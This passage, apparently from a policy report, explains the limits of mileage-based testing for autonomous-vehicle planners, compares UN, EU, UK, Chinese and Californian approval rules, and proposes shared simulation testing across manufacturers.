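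Driving the required mileage can expose frequent errors but provides little evidence about crash risk. At Waymo's measured rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the expected number in 50,000 miles is about 0.03. A planner ten times as dangerous would still have about a 72% chance of completing that distance without an injury crash. The argument that a planner is safe therefore has to rest mostly on the safety case.

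California's rules also require reports on mileage, hard braking, system failures and immobilised vehicles. They let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, as it did with the freeway ban, instead of suspending the whole service.

Other authorities use different combinations of tests and documents:

| Rules | Status | Evidence about how the car drives |
|---|---|---|
| UN draft regulation on automated driving systems | Countries can object until the end of January 2027 | Safety case, audit of the manufacturer's safety management, track and road tests, monitoring after release |
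| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Adopted in 2022, initially for up to 1,500 cars of each type a year | Scenario analysis, audit, physical tests, validated simulation and reports after release |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024, with the full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Principles meant to ensure at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers, with detailed requirements to follow |
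| China's national pilot programme | Began in 2023, with the first two permits for conditionally automated cars in December 2025 | Safety assessment, simulation, track tests and road tests for each model |

The UN regulation will bind only the countries that apply it. The United States does not take part in that approval system.

The UN, EU and Californian rules require evidence about the whole driving system, which includes the planner. They do not require a separate proof or test of the planner, which would be hard to define for an end-to-end network. A regulator can still ask for evidence about decisions, such as whether the car stays stopped for a school bus after its predictions change.

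Neither the laws in the table nor the US federal and Californian rules appear to require tests in which automated cars from different makers drive together. A company can use human drivers, scripted cars or copies of its own planner as the other road users in its tests, and so meet the requirements without finding out whether its car can pass a competitor's on a narrow street. California's reports on immobilised vehicles could reveal such problems, but only after they have happened.

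Repeated testing across makers would be feasible in simulation. If four companies each released an update every six weeks, there would be about 35 releases a year, and retesting four pairings for each release would take about 140 sets of tests. The companies would not have to reveal their networks' weights, because each could connect its planner to a shared simulator that exchanged only observations and actions. They would have to agree on what counts as passing, including how long two cars may block a street before they fail the test.
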